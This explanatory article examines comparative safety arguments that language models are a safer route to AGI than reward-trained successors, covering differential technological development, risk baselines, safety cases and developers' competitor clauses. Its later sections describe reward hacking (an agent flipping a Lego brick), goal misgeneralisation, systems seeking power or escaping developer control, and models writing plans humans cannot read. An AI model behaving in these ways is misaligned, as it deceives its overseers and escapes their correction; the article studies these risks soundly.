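# Comparative Safety Arguments: When a Current AI Technology Is Preferable to a More Dangerous Successor

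## What the argument claims and where it came from

A comparative safety argument favours a technology because its feasible alternatives are more dangerous, not because it is safe. In artificial intelligence, the argument usually concerns language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nadav Brandes, a computational biologist, made a clear argument of this kind in April 2023, a month after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. He compared routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at human level or above, though definitions differ on the exact threshold. He argued that language models are a safer route than open-ended reinforcement learning because they reason in readable text and their training pushes them less towards pursuing goals or surpassing human ability.

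Brandes considered the least dangerous roadmap to AGI then available to be one where progress came from software that chains together many calls to models of about GPT-4's strength, while the few companies able to train much stronger models held back. He said this was still dangerous and that he was not telling anybody to relax.

### The basic terms

Developers build a language model in stages, starting with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a large body of mostly human text. The model predicts the next word or word fragment in a passage from the words before it, and the training software adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring the prediction closer to what the human author wrote. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text plausibly.

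Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system using scores instead of text. The system attempts a task, a person or a program scores the result, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned a high score. The designers choose what to score, and the training process determines how the system earns it. In the open-ended form that worried Brandes, a system works out how to solve problems without human examples to keep its methods close to human ones. Most developers now pretrain a model on text and then apply RL to it, so a single product can combine a present technology with its feared replacement.

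A language model by itself returns text and stops. Programmers turn it into a language model agent, a system that plans and acts over many steps, by adding scaffolding. Scaffolding is ordinary software that splits up a task, feeds the model prompts and handles its outputs. Auto-GPT, from the spring of 2023, was an early language model agent. A model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards an answer, which people and monitoring software can read.

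The successor is the technology that would replace the present one as the main route to more capable AI. A counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if somebody chose differently. "Brain-inspired systems will overtake language models by 2035" is a forecast, while "This would happen two years later if investors kept their money in language models" is a counterfactual. Comparative safety arguments need both kinds of statement, and good evidence for the forecast may be no evidence for the counterfactual.

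### The four premises

In its full form the argument has four premises:

1. The present technology is less dangerous than the successor at comparable capability.
2. The successor is feasible.
3. Favouring the present technology makes the successor later, rarer or better prepared for.
4. The gain from this exceeds the present technology's own risk.

It follows that people who want less danger overall should favour the present technology. "Favouring" can include funding, legislation and a researcher's choice of topic, or it can mean only dropping one's opposition.

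The words "at comparable capability" matter because a weak system of almost any design does less harm than a strong one. Comparing a 2023 chatbot with an imagined superhuman learner reveals little about the two designs, because the systems differ so much in ability. The premise about timing is also difficult, because the present technology may make its successor later or less likely (displacement) or sooner or more likely (hastening). The same technology can do some of each.

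Invented figures show how much the conclusion depends on each premise. Suppose the present technology carries a 5% chance of catastrophe and the successor carries a 20% chance. Without support, developers abandon the present technology and go straight to the successor. Supporting the present technology reduces the probability that anyone ever builds the successor from 100% to 50%. The world then faces the 5% risk first and, if it avoids catastrophe, a 50% chance of facing the 20% risk. The total risk is 5% + (95% × 50% × 20%) = 14.5%, which is lower than 20%, so the argument succeeds. Each later row of the table changes one assumption and keeps the others.

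| What changes | Risk without favouring | Risk with favouring |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20% | 14.5% |
| The successor carries only a 5% risk, like the present technology | 5% | 7.4% |
| Nobody can build the successor | 0% | 5% |
| Favouring the present technology does not make the successor any less likely | 20% | 24% |
| The present technology carries a 15% risk | 20% | 23.5% |

In every row but the top one, favouring the present technology makes things worse. In the bottom row, the present technology is still the safer of the two, at 15%, and favouring it still halves the chance of the successor, but people take on all of one large risk to avoid half of a slightly larger one. With these figures, the policy breaks even when the present technology's risk is about 11%. If the present technology is at least as dangerous as the successor, the argument fails however long the delay, because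 the total risk never falls below that of the present technology alone.

A critic therefore needs to refute only one premise. One critic may argue that language models are the more dangerous technology. Another may grant that they are safer but argue that their revenue pays for the chips and researchers that will produce the successor.

Brandes's own case is weakest on timing. He suggested that if people believed GPT-4-level models were enough for roughly human-level systems, they might be more willing to pause the training of stronger ones, as a well-known open letter had recently urged. But he also thought the chaining of existing models was almost inevitable, short of an international ban. If programmers will chain models anyway, recommending it changes little, and nearly all the benefit has to come from restraint by the companies that train the largest models. Developers instead went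 on to train much stronger models and deliberately built agents out of them.

### Safer, worth promoting, safe enough

The sentence "language models are the safe path" can express three different conclusions, and a writer can slide from one to another without noticing.

The claim that the current technology is "safer than the alternative" only compares the dangers of the two and is not a recommendation. If the successor will arrive on schedule regardless, the current technology may be much safer and still add to the total risk, as in the 24% row of the table.

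The verdict "worth promoting" requires all four premises, plus a check on whether the same money or political effort would do more good elsewhere, such as on a third design or on slowing both technologies. It can apply to one use of a technology and not to another. Brandes wanted people to support, or at least not oppose, systems that chain pure language models together. He saw a special danger in training that makes a model plan ahead and scores it on results that come much later.

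Whether a technology is safe enough depends on how much risk is acceptable, which a comparison with another technology cannot establish. A total risk of 14.5% is lower than one of 20%, but nobody would board an aircraft with a 14.5% chance of crashing just because another airline was worse. Conversely, if two medicines both have trivial side effects, the slightly riskier one may still be acceptable. Brandes claimed that language models were safer than the alternative and suggested tentatively that they were worth promoting, but he denied that they were safe enough, so it would be a misreading to take his case as reassurance.

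### The preferred order of arrival

The general idea is about twenty years older than its use on language models. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) raised it in *Existential Risks*, a paper about threats to humanity's survival or long-term potential. He started by arguing that the world probably cannot stop the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, because there are too many independent powers and too little surveillance to enforce a complete ban, at least when the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach could destroy humanity if the banned technology is tiny machines that copy themselves in the natural environment.

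People can influence how fast different technologies develop and, to some extent, the order in which they arrive. Bostrom coined the term "differential technological development" for the policy of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. He wanted vaccines, protective gear and sensors developed before biological weapons, and defences against nanotechnology in place before many states could use it to attack. He considered advances that help attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a responsible country makes them.

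A year later he applied the idea to two future technologies that he thought could each destroy humanity. One was superintelligence, meaning an intellect that far outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The other was advanced nanotechnology in the hands of armies or terrorists. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) argues that if superintelligence is feasible, somebody will probably build it sooner or later, so humanity will have to take that risk in any case. If superintelligence comes first and goes well, it can help remove the danger from nanotechnology. If nanotechnology comes first, humanity must survive it and then face superintelligence as well. Bostrom concluded that overall risk seemed lowest if people built superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care.

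The argument for developing superintelligence before nanotechnology depends on an asymmetry. Superintelligence would greatly reduce the risks of nanotechnology, but Bostrom judged in his earlier paper that nanotechnology would do little to reduce the risks of superintelligence. (He allowed one exception, in case it matters that superintelligence arrives through copying human brains, which nanotechnology would make much easier.) The step from "first" to "as soon as possible" is less secure. It works if the gamble on superintelligence has the same odds whenever humanity takes it. If another decade of research would improve those odds, the benefit of developing superintelligence before nanotechnology has to be weighed against the benefit of waiting, so the preferred order does not determine how fast to proceed.

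Bostrom is more cautious about speed in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's summary of part of the fourteenth chapter, he thinks faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad, partly because it brings machine intelligence sooner. In the same chapter, he returns to the question of order, including whether brain emulation, the copying of a human brain in software, should come before AI.

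The principle proved hard to apply. A university handout on the book, *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, lays out the arguments on each side, and some technologies appear on both. Cognitive enhancement is dangerous because it is another path towards superintelligence, and helpful because cleverer people might work out how to control one. The handout also gives an argument against slowing AI research at all. It holds that society will not take the prospect of superintelligence seriously enough to prepare until a large research effort is under way. An effort that starts earlier has less existing technology to build on, so it takes longer to succeed and leaves more years for preparation. On this reasoning, early work on a dangerous technology can make people better prepared for it. The argument's weak point is its assumption that people who are warned will prepare, which is a claim about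 politics more than about technology.

The idea was little known outside a small community until *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) presented it as a principle for research funders and regulators. In the post announcing their preprint, Sandbrink and colleagues credited Bostrom's book and said that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively. They distinguished technologies that increase risk from those that reduce it, and divided the latter into defensive, safety and substitute technologies. A vaccine is defensive because it protects people from a pathogen without changing the pathogen. A safety technology makes a hazardous technology less dangerous, as a containment vessel does for a reactor. A substitute does the same job as the hazardous technology at lower risk. Their model for the approach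 was climate policy, in which governments have given preference to low-emission technologies.

Sandbrink and colleagues named two conditions for using the principle. Somebody must be able to foresee or identify what the technologies will do, and somebody must be able to change their relative timing. They found that both conditions sometimes hold, so anyone applying the principle to a new case must show that they hold there. They also found that the principle can still be useful late in the spread of a harmful technology. For AI, there was little groundwork to build on. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) observed that researchers had spent considerable effort on estimating when advanced AI would arrive, and apparently much less on which arrival date for superintelligence would best reduce existential risk.

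The principle has since entered AI policy more widely. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) says that interest in it has recently grown in connection with several advanced technologies, including synthetic biology and artificial superintelligence. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, uses the same idea in its essay *preparing for launch* to seek the right sequence of technologies and public investment in those that favour defence over offence.

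The arguments about language models that began to appear in 2023 belong with the substitutes. They differ from the climate case in two ways. First, most people who prefer language models concede that these might cause a catastrophe, which wind turbines could not. Second, language models share chips, laboratories and many methods with their possible successors, so money spent on them may also advance the technology they were supposed to replace, whereas wind turbines do not help anyone build a better coal plant.

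Some writers on AI strategy also thought that agents built from language models and scaffolding could be unusually easy to inspect, because their goals and plans would be written in ordinary language. They worried that this advantage might be unique to language models and would be lost if another kind of AI made them uncompetitive.

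## Choosing the alternatives and the baseline

The claim that language models are safer is incomplete without a baseline, the state of the world against which their risk is measured. An analyst has to choose the baseline before estimating any risk, and that choice can determine the conclusion. Brandes compared language models with open-ended reinforcement learning. A regulator deciding whether to license a new model would more naturally compare it with the models already on sale, and a campaigner for a ban would compare it with a world without such models.

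### Four baselines for one claim

Suppose developing language models all the way to AGI carries a 5% chance of catastrophe. The table compares this risk with four baselines, again using invented figures. The last column gives the marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what would exist without it.

| Baseline | Risk under the baseline | Marginal risk of language models |
|---|---|---|
| No advanced AI | 0% | +5 points |
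| Today's systems, frozen | 1% | +4 points |
| The likeliest successor | 20% | −15 points |
| The safest feasible successor | 3% | +2 points |

The language models are the same in every row, yet they are safer in only one.

The comparison with no advanced AI suits the question of whether to build such systems at all. The zero covers only catastrophes that AI causes. A world without advanced AI would still have wars and pandemics, without whatever help AI might have offered against them. If that help reduced risk by six points, the first row would change from +5 to −1. Bostrom's case for building superintelligence before nanotechnology relied on a benefit of this kind. He also doubted that anyone could enforce a complete ban, and if nobody can, the world this baseline describes is not an available choice.

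Freezing today's systems means developers stop training stronger models while people go on using the existing ones. The risk from a frozen model can still grow. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that capabilities nobody specified can emerge from scaffolding and fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). A freeze therefore has to cover more than the size of the model. It also needs a date, since a freeze in 2023 would have left much weaker systems in use than one in 2026. Brandes's preferred roadmap was close to a freeze on models but not on scaffolding.

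A comparative safety argument normally uses the most likely successor, which can mislead when there are several candidates. If a successor with a 20% risk has a 60% chance of replacing language models, and one with a 2% risk has the other 40%, the expected risk is (60% × 20%) + (40% × 2%) = 12.8%. Language models are still safer, but by only about half the margin in the table.

The safest feasible successor is the right comparison for a funder or government that could steer research towards a third design. This comparison is useful only if the successor could actually be built, since anyone can imagine a perfectly safe machine. Some researchers say they have safer designs in mind, but those claims need separate testing. Advocates of language models are also tempted to choose the worst rival for comparison, and critics to choose the best.

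The useful baseline is what would happen if the decision went the other way, so it depends on who is deciding. A single company can't bring about a world without advanced AI by ceasing to train models, but a treaty among all the countries able to train them might come close.

### Holding capability, date and scale equal

A fair comparison of two designs holds capability equal, but capability has no single scale. Two systems may score the same on a mathematics exam while one is far better at carrying out a plan over several weeks. Matching systems on the abilities that matter to the hazard, such as finding weaknesses in computer networks, is better than matching them on a general score.

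The date matters because the same system would face different defences in 2028 and in 2038. If the successor arrives ten years later and does less damage, part of the reason may be ten years of improvements in computer security.

Scale of use can reverse a comparison, because a technology that is safer per task can do more damage in total if people use it more. Suppose language models make one dangerous error in every million tasks and the successor makes three. If people give language models ten billion tasks a year and the successor one billion, the language models make 10,000 dangerous errors a year and the successor makes 3,000.

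Holding everything equal can also hide part of the danger. Because of its design, a successor that learned from far fewer examples would reach dangerous capability sooner and more cheaply. Suppose it carries a 10% risk at the same capability as a language model, but would in practice become much more capable and carry a 20% risk. The 10% figure is right for judging which design is safer, but someone choosing a policy needs the 20% figure, because capability, date and scale will change as they naturally would under that policy.

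### What a choice causes

Even a well-matched comparison can show a difference that the technology didn't cause. For example, 1% of firms building language models might have a serious accident each year, compared with 4% of firms building agents trained mainly by reward. The design may explain the difference, or cautious firms may have happened to choose language models. In the second case, ordering the careless firms to switch would leave their accident rate at 4%.

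Causal modelling has a notation for this distinction. P(accident | language model) is the accident rate among firms that chose language models. P(accident | do(language model)) is the rate if an intervention, marked by "do", made firms use language models regardless of what the firms would have chosen. Favouring a technology is an intervention, so a comparative safety argument needs the second rate, but most of the available evidence is about the first.

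This doubt applies to several advantages of language models. Readable output plausibly follows from training on human text. Many outside researchers now test language models, but that may only be because these were the leading products when public concern rose. The same researchers might turn to a successor within months.

A further question is whether a choice made things worse than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, built a statistical measure on the most widely accepted philosophical definition, under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, had nobody performed it. They replaced "had nobody performed it" with a comparison to a chosen default action. For an action *a* with outcome *y* in circumstances *x*, the harm is

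h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y\* | a, x, y) × max{0, U(ā, x, y\*) − U(a, x, y)}

Here ā is the default action, y\* is an outcome that the default might have produced, and U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected. The sum runs over every possible y\*, and the "max" keeps only the cases in which the default would have turned out better. Expected harm is the average of h over the action's possible outcomes. Benefit is defined the same way, but it keeps only the cases in which the action turned out better. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the action's expected value minus the default's.

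Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. Another cures 80% and kills 20%. The first treatment kills no one, but half of the patients the second kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated. Doctors strongly prefer the first treatment, although both have the same survival rate.

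Richens and colleagues were writing about single decisions such as drug doses, but their measure can also separate the catastrophes a policy causes from those it prevents, which the total-risk arithmetic does not do. In the earlier example, favouring the present technology cut the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 14.5%. If the default is not favouring it, and the two outcomes are statistically independent, then favouring it has an 80% × 14.5% = 11.6% chance of causing a catastrophe the default would have avoided, and a 20% × 85.5% = 17.1% chance of preventing one. The difference is 5.5 points, the same as the reduction in total risk. Somebody who thinks causing a catastrophe is one and a half times as bad as failing to prevent one would still reject the policy, because 1.5 × 11.6% is 17.4%, which is more than 17.1%.

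The estimates of harm and benefit depend heavily on the independence assumption. If every world that is lost under the policy would have been lost anyway, the harm is zero and the benefit is 5.5%. Outcome data could not show which assumption is true, because nobody can observe the same world both with and without the policy. The estimates also depend on the default. If the default is a world with no advanced AI and no catastrophe of its own, the whole 14.5% counts as harm. Medicine has conventional defaults, such as a placebo or standard clinical practice, but AI policy has no agreed equivalent.

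### Testing whether a successor is feasible

Evidence on whether anyone can build a successor comes mainly from developers' plans, surveys of researchers and the history of earlier advances, and each bears on a slightly different question.

Google DeepMind, one of the largest AI developers, plans its safety work on the assumption that the current paradigm will continue. A paradigm is a family of AI systems that share a basic way of being built and trained. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, defend the assumption with six claims. Three of them answer the objection that progress will hit a wall:

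- Greater computing power, more data and more efficient algorithms have driven progress in the long run.
- All of these can plausibly keep growing at recent rates for about five years.
- Further growth is likely to go on producing more capable systems.

The computing power used in the biggest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. One analysis that Shah and colleagues cite found that a run 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's would be technically possible by 2030.

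The other three claims are replies to the objection that a new paradigm will take over. The present paradigm has a head start in expertise and investment, companies have less reason to fund alternatives while it keeps delivering, and Shah and colleagues know of no mature alternative that shows similar promise. They acknowledge the counterargument that rising costs make a cheaper method more attractive, and they admit that their case is not decisive because science has many examples of paradigm shifts. A new approach usually looks immature until shortly before it succeeds, so the lack of a visible rival is better evidence about the next two years than about the next ten.

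Their definition of the "current paradigm" covers any approach that scales up learning and search, including deep reinforcement learning, which was used to train the systems that beat human champions at Go. A shift from language models to agents shaped mainly by reward would still fall within it. Their examples of a real break are software copies of human minds and systems that do very little learning. Their evidence therefore gives no reason to think that the successor Brandes fears is infeasible. If anything, it suggests that the successor is feasible, since the same chips and investment would serve both language models and reward-shaped agents.

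Academic opinion looks more sceptical. AAAI (2025), a professional association of AI researchers, surveyed its community. According to the Brookings commentary *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce general intelligence.

The 76% figure needs careful interpretation. About a fifth of the 475 respondents were students, and two-thirds gave a university as their main affiliation. Respondents also chose which themes to answer questions about. Just over 55% answered those on reasoning, 36% those for the chapter *AI Perception vs. Reality*, and 31% those on AI with a physical body. If a similar share answered the questions on general intelligence, the figure is 76% of roughly 150 to 260 people. AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, before developers released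 the strongest of today's models.

Even taken at face value, the result concerns only whether present methods are enough. It does not show that any particular successor would work, and a respondent could consistently believe that AGI is a century away whatever the method. The answers on reasoning hint at what many respondents had in mind. Of those who answered these questions, 61.8% thought human-level reasoning would require at least half of the techniques to be symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. A language model joined to a logic engine is a very different successor from an agent trained by reward, and might well be easier to inspect.

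Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, accepts for the sake of argument that AGI needs a new paradigm, but denies that this makes AGI distant. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), he applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer we should expect it to continue. Language models and the transformer, the network design behind them, date from 2017. He therefore expects an equally revolutionary advance in about nine more years, with a 25% chance of one within three.

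The formula behind these numbers follows from one assumption. Let *a* be the years since the last advance and *T* the unknown number of years until the next one, so that the whole gap between them is a + T. Assume that the present is a random moment in that gap, as likely to fall in any one part of it as in any other of equal length. The fraction of the gap already past, a/(a + T), is then equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The wait is longer than *t* years exactly when this fraction is smaller than a/(a + t), so

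P(T > t) = a/(a + t)

Setting this to one half gives the median, t = a. At the 25th percentile, the chance of a longer wait is 75%, so a/(a + t) = 3/4 and t = a/3, which is three years when a = 9. For deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, a = 16 and the 25th percentile is a little over five years.

This is weak evidence, because the formula's only input is the age of the last advance and the range it gives is too wide to rule out much. With a = 9, it gives a 10% chance that the next advance comes within one year and a 10% chance that it takes more than 81 years.

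The answer also depends on which advance the wait is counted from. Alexander's own list of landmarks includes the chain of thought in 2024, which gives a 25th percentile of eight months, and the multi-layer perceptron (an early neural network) in 1967, which gives almost twenty years. The present is also hardly a random moment, because people are asking about the end of the language-model era only now that language models have become so successful. The median wait also grows with time, from nine years now to thirteen if nothing has replaced language models by 2030.

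Beyond the formula, Alexander notes that there are far more AI researchers than there were, that AI systems may soon speed up the search, and that the computing power needed to exploit a new idea already exists. He therefore treats the rule as an upper bound on the expected wait. These reasons are stronger than the formula, but they support only the arrival of some important advance. They don't show that it would be more dangerous than language models, or that supporting language models would affect when it arrives.

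This evidence makes it unsafe to assume that a successor is impossible, but it gives no reliable date for one. Feasibility is the easier premise to defend for successors close to existing reinforcement learning. An argument about a radically different design needs evidence about that design, such as a small working system that improves when scaled up.

### Comparison in safety cases and release decisions

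Engineers and companies already make smaller comparisons of the same kind. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies to classify the arguments in AI safety cases. In what they call a comparative argument, the developer tries to show that a system is no worse than a reference system on defined measures of safety. Developers often use this argument because they have no correct answer to test the system against.

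The review found that comparative claims often relied on a system being "no worse than" a baseline, with no statement of whether anyone had shown the baseline itself to be safe or how much worse would be too much. Lee and colleagues propose requiring developers to state both, show that the two systems do the same task in the same setting, and justify the choice of comparator.

Their worked example is a government pilot that replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with OpenAI's GPT-4o. On 200 synthetic bids, human pairs were inconsistent 3.0% of the time and human-AI pairs 2.8%, a marginal risk of −0.2 points. The example is admirably explicit, but such a number may establish little. Two reviewers can agree and both be wrong, and 0.2 points on 200 bids is less than half of one bid. The acceptance threshold was 5%, so the human-AI pairs could have been noticeably less consistent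 than the human pairs and still have passed that part of the test.

Another common comparator is an earlier version of the same system, but with this baseline a slow decline can go unnoticed. Suppose each update makes the reviewers inconsistent on one more bid in 200, a change too small for the test to detect. Each version passes when compared with the previous one, but after six updates the inconsistency has doubled from 3% to 6%. A comparison with the original human reviewers would have revealed the decline.

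The debate over open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, made marginal risk a common term in AI policy. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued that showing somebody could misuse such a model is not enough. Under their framework, the analyst identifies a specific threat, establishes how serious it already is without open models and what defences exist, provides evidence of the added risk, assesses how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. If a model only repeats instructions that a search engine would find, its marginal risk is small even when the instructions are dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues concluded that existing research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological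 weapons, which does not mean that the risk is low.

The framework takes the surrounding technology as given, which is a problem when that technology consists of other AI models. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a new language model counts as safe because it does at least as well on safety tests as ChatGPT and Gemini. If those models are unsafe, the new one may be too.

### Competitors as the baseline

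Some companies have written comparisons with competitors into their safety policies. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. An earlier version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from October 2024, allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection. Anthropic's stated reason was that it would then add little to the overall risk.

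Many small increases in risk can add up to a large one. Suppose three careful developers each have a system with an independent 1% chance of catastrophe, and a careless fourth has a system with a 4% chance. The combined risk is about 6.9%. If each careful developer then relaxes until its own risk is 3.9%, still slightly better than the careless one, the combined risk rises to about 14.8%, even though no single decision adds as much as three percentage points. If a fifth developer enters at 6%, the others can repeat the process. These increases tend to persist because a company that has dropped an expensive safeguard has little commercial reason to restore it when its competitors improve.

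The companies reply that holding back alone may achieve nothing, because customers would move to the less careful developer, which would gain money and influence while the danger stayed the same. Both companies also attached conditions. OpenAI promised to confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, make sure the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's. Anthropic promised to acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the United States government for regulation.

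The strength of the reply depends on the hazard. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one model that will provide it, so once such a model is freely available, a second adds little. But each system that might escape its developer's control is a separate chance of disaster, and a competitor's recklessness does not make one's own system safer. A clause that lowered protection against misuse could therefore be defensible in circumstances where the same clause, applied to loss of control, would not be. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would account for this difference if the company applied it strictly, but the policy left that judgement to OpenAI.

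## Comparing models that imitate people with agents trained by reward

The premise that language models are less dangerous than a similarly capable successor rests largely on how a system acquired its abilities. A system pretrained on human text learned what people do, while one trained by reward learned what earns a high score, so the two might pass the same exam and still behave differently when an unforeseen shortcut appears.

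### Where a system's abilities come from

Steven Byrnes researches the safety of brain-like AGI, his term for a future AI that learns by methods like those of the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he reasons that a competent output needs an explanation, since random outputs are almost never competent. He argues that today's language models produce a given output mainly because a person would write something like it in similar circumstances, whereas a brain-like AGI would produce it as part of a plan that it favours because of its past and present rewards.

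Pretraining turns records of other people's behaviour directly into the model's own behaviour, without the model wanting anything. If the next letter in a passage is "a", training makes the model more likely to produce "a" in that context. Human imitation depends on what the person wants. Someone who sees a person she admires skateboarding may take it up, but if she despises the skateboarder, she may become less likely to. Byrnes traces these wants back to reward signals in the brain.

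This matters for safety because a model that imitates people copies their other habits along with the skill. People who give kind or honest replies are not usually planning a betrayal, so a model that reproduces such replies probably inherits some of that pattern. A reward score contains no information about these habits. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give the example of a 2017 experiment in which researchers wanted a reinforcement learning agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones. The researchers rewarded the agent for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to flip the red brick over. Few people asked to stack bricks would do that, so a model that copies people would be unlikely to do it either.

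Current models combine both methods, so the useful comparison is how much each contributes. After pretraining, developers usually apply feedback training, in which people or another model rate the answers. Many then add training on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that has to pass tests. Byrnes illustrates the contributions with a difficult mathematical proof. The first two columns of the table give his figures, which he calls a guess. The last column converts each improvement into bits, where one bit is a doubling of the chance of success.

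| Stage | Chance of a correct proof | Improvement in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random initialisation | 1e-50 | |
| After pretraining | 0.1% | 156.1 |
| After feedback training | 1% | 3.3 |
| After training on checkable answers | 30% | 4.9 |

A probability of 1e-50 means one chance in 1 followed by fifty zeros. Pretraining supplies about 95% of the bits, a little less than the 99% Byrnes attributes to imitation in general. He says the later stages change the model's internal numbers much less than pretraining does. Feedback training uses far less computing power and often includes a penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Training on checkable answers uses more computing power, but as he understands it, most of that goes to generating attempts.

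The calculation shows where the model's ability came from but doesn't predict how the model will use it. The two later stages together multiply the chance of success by 300. If one in 300 of the pretrained model's attempts at a task is a form of cheating, and the scorer rewards only that form, the same amount of selection is enough to make cheating the normal behaviour. A model can therefore get nearly all its skill from human text and still acquire a bad habit from a comparatively small amount of reward. Byrnes describes the later stages as favouring some pretrained patterns over others, and warns that this may stop being true if training on checkable answers grows enough.

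### The claims made for language models in 2023

In 2023, Brandes and several others argued that language model agents might be a relatively safe route. The others were Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped start the evaluation team that later became the nonprofit METR; Owen Cotton-Barratt, who wrote a long guide to the strategic implications of language models; and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Their arguments contain four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true: the agent's steps are legible, training puts little pressure on the model to become an agent, its abilities stay anchored to human level, and its goals are written in ordinary language.

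Christiano gave most weight to the fact that people can follow the steps these agents take. Programmers build the agents from parts that do tasks people understand, and the parts pass their results to one another in a form people can read. Auto-GPT pursued a goal by taking individual steps that a person would rate highly, so each step depended on the model's estimate of what people would do. Nobody had to define a measurable target that the system might exploit. He thought such agents might reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared, meaning behaviour that earns a score without doing the task as intended. He also expected good scaffolding to let weaker models do a given job, and he considered weaker models less likely to be secretly disloyal. He was still ambivalent about speeding up such agents, because faster progress could leave people less time to react to the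 risks. He tentatively guessed that the net effect would be good, but he advised against speeding them up as a way of improving safety.

The claim about agency depends on what training rewards. Brandes counted a system as an agent if it works out a plan for answering a question and then carries it out, but not if it computes the answer directly, even if it can describe plans in detail. He imagined two language models that give equally satisfactory answers, one of which can also write text that helps its future self carry out a plan no human would understand. Nothing in ordinary language-model training favours the second model. But he expected people to discover that agents work better when the underlying model has been trained to communicate with its future self, and he argued against training models this way.

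Cotton-Barratt refined this distinction by describing three ways an agent built from language models could acquire its agency. The model could imitate an agent described in its training text, developers could select for agency by fine-tuning the model on results, or programmers could write the agency into the scaffolding code around the model. He found selection frightening because nobody would understand the goals it produced. He preferred scaffolding because overseers could read the agent's plans and edit its goals. He proposed allowing fine-tuning for helpful and truthful answers to particular requests, but not for effectiveness at large tasks in the outside world.

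Brandes based the claim about human-level ability on games. A system that predicts the moves of human chess players has little reason to become much better than they are, whereas AlphaZero, which learned by maximising its results, was not tied to human ability in this way. Cotton-Barratt likewise expected the rapid improvement from pretraining to slow somewhere around human level. He compared the models to a large workforce of fairly expert people who are all slightly drunk. A reader objected that perfect prediction of human text would require superhuman intelligence, and that the text includes the output of computer programs, which no person could predict unaided. Cotton-Barratt replied that he expected progress to slow, not stop, because it would then depend on other mechanisms, which would probably be slower. His guide included fine-tuning on tasks with a clear measure of success as one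 such mechanism.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini relied most on agents whose goals are stated in language. These agents keep their beliefs, desires and plans in files as English sentences, which software feeds to a language model. To get the Lego bricks stacked, a user would write that instruction down, and the model would not treat flipping a brick as stacking it. The same method should help when an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. In another experiment they describe, an agent learned to open chests with keys in a place with many chests and few keys. When it was moved to a place with many keys, it treated collecting them as a goal in itself. An agent with written instructions that keys are for opening chests should stop collecting them once it has enough.

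Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied the argument to the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of the chance that AGI escapes human control with catastrophic results. The estimate multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on AGI and on the preceding steps. They gave a modest and a large version of their reduction to this estimate.

| Proposition | Carlsmith | Modest reduction | Large reduction |
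|---|---|---|---|
| Building AGI that avoids seeking power is much harder | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| All four | 10% | 1.9% | 0.05% |

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini intended the table as an illustration. Its figures cover the risk from AGI in general, including the possibility that developers build something other than language agents. If those other systems kept Carlsmith's 10% risk, reducing the total to 0.05% would require at least 99.5% confidence that AGI would take the form of language agents, even if language agents carried no risk. Yet Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini acknowledged that reinforcement learning agents might do better on tasks that need practical know-how or experimentation, and that this would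 attract investment.

They also considered whether the language model inside an agent might develop goals of its own. They thought this unlikely to cause trouble, because nobody would tell the model that its outputs drove an agent, and because its weights would not change while the agent ran. This argument applies much better to GPT-4 inside a separate program than to a model trained specifically to act as an agent.

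### Why brain-like AGI would lack these protections

Byrnes expects AGI to come from a new paradigm in which AI does not learn its behaviour by imitating human text. He considers MuZero, which learned games through reinforcement learning, the closest existing system, though the brain-like AGI he expects would not be exactly like it. Such an AI could observe people and read what they write, but it would treat this as information about the world.

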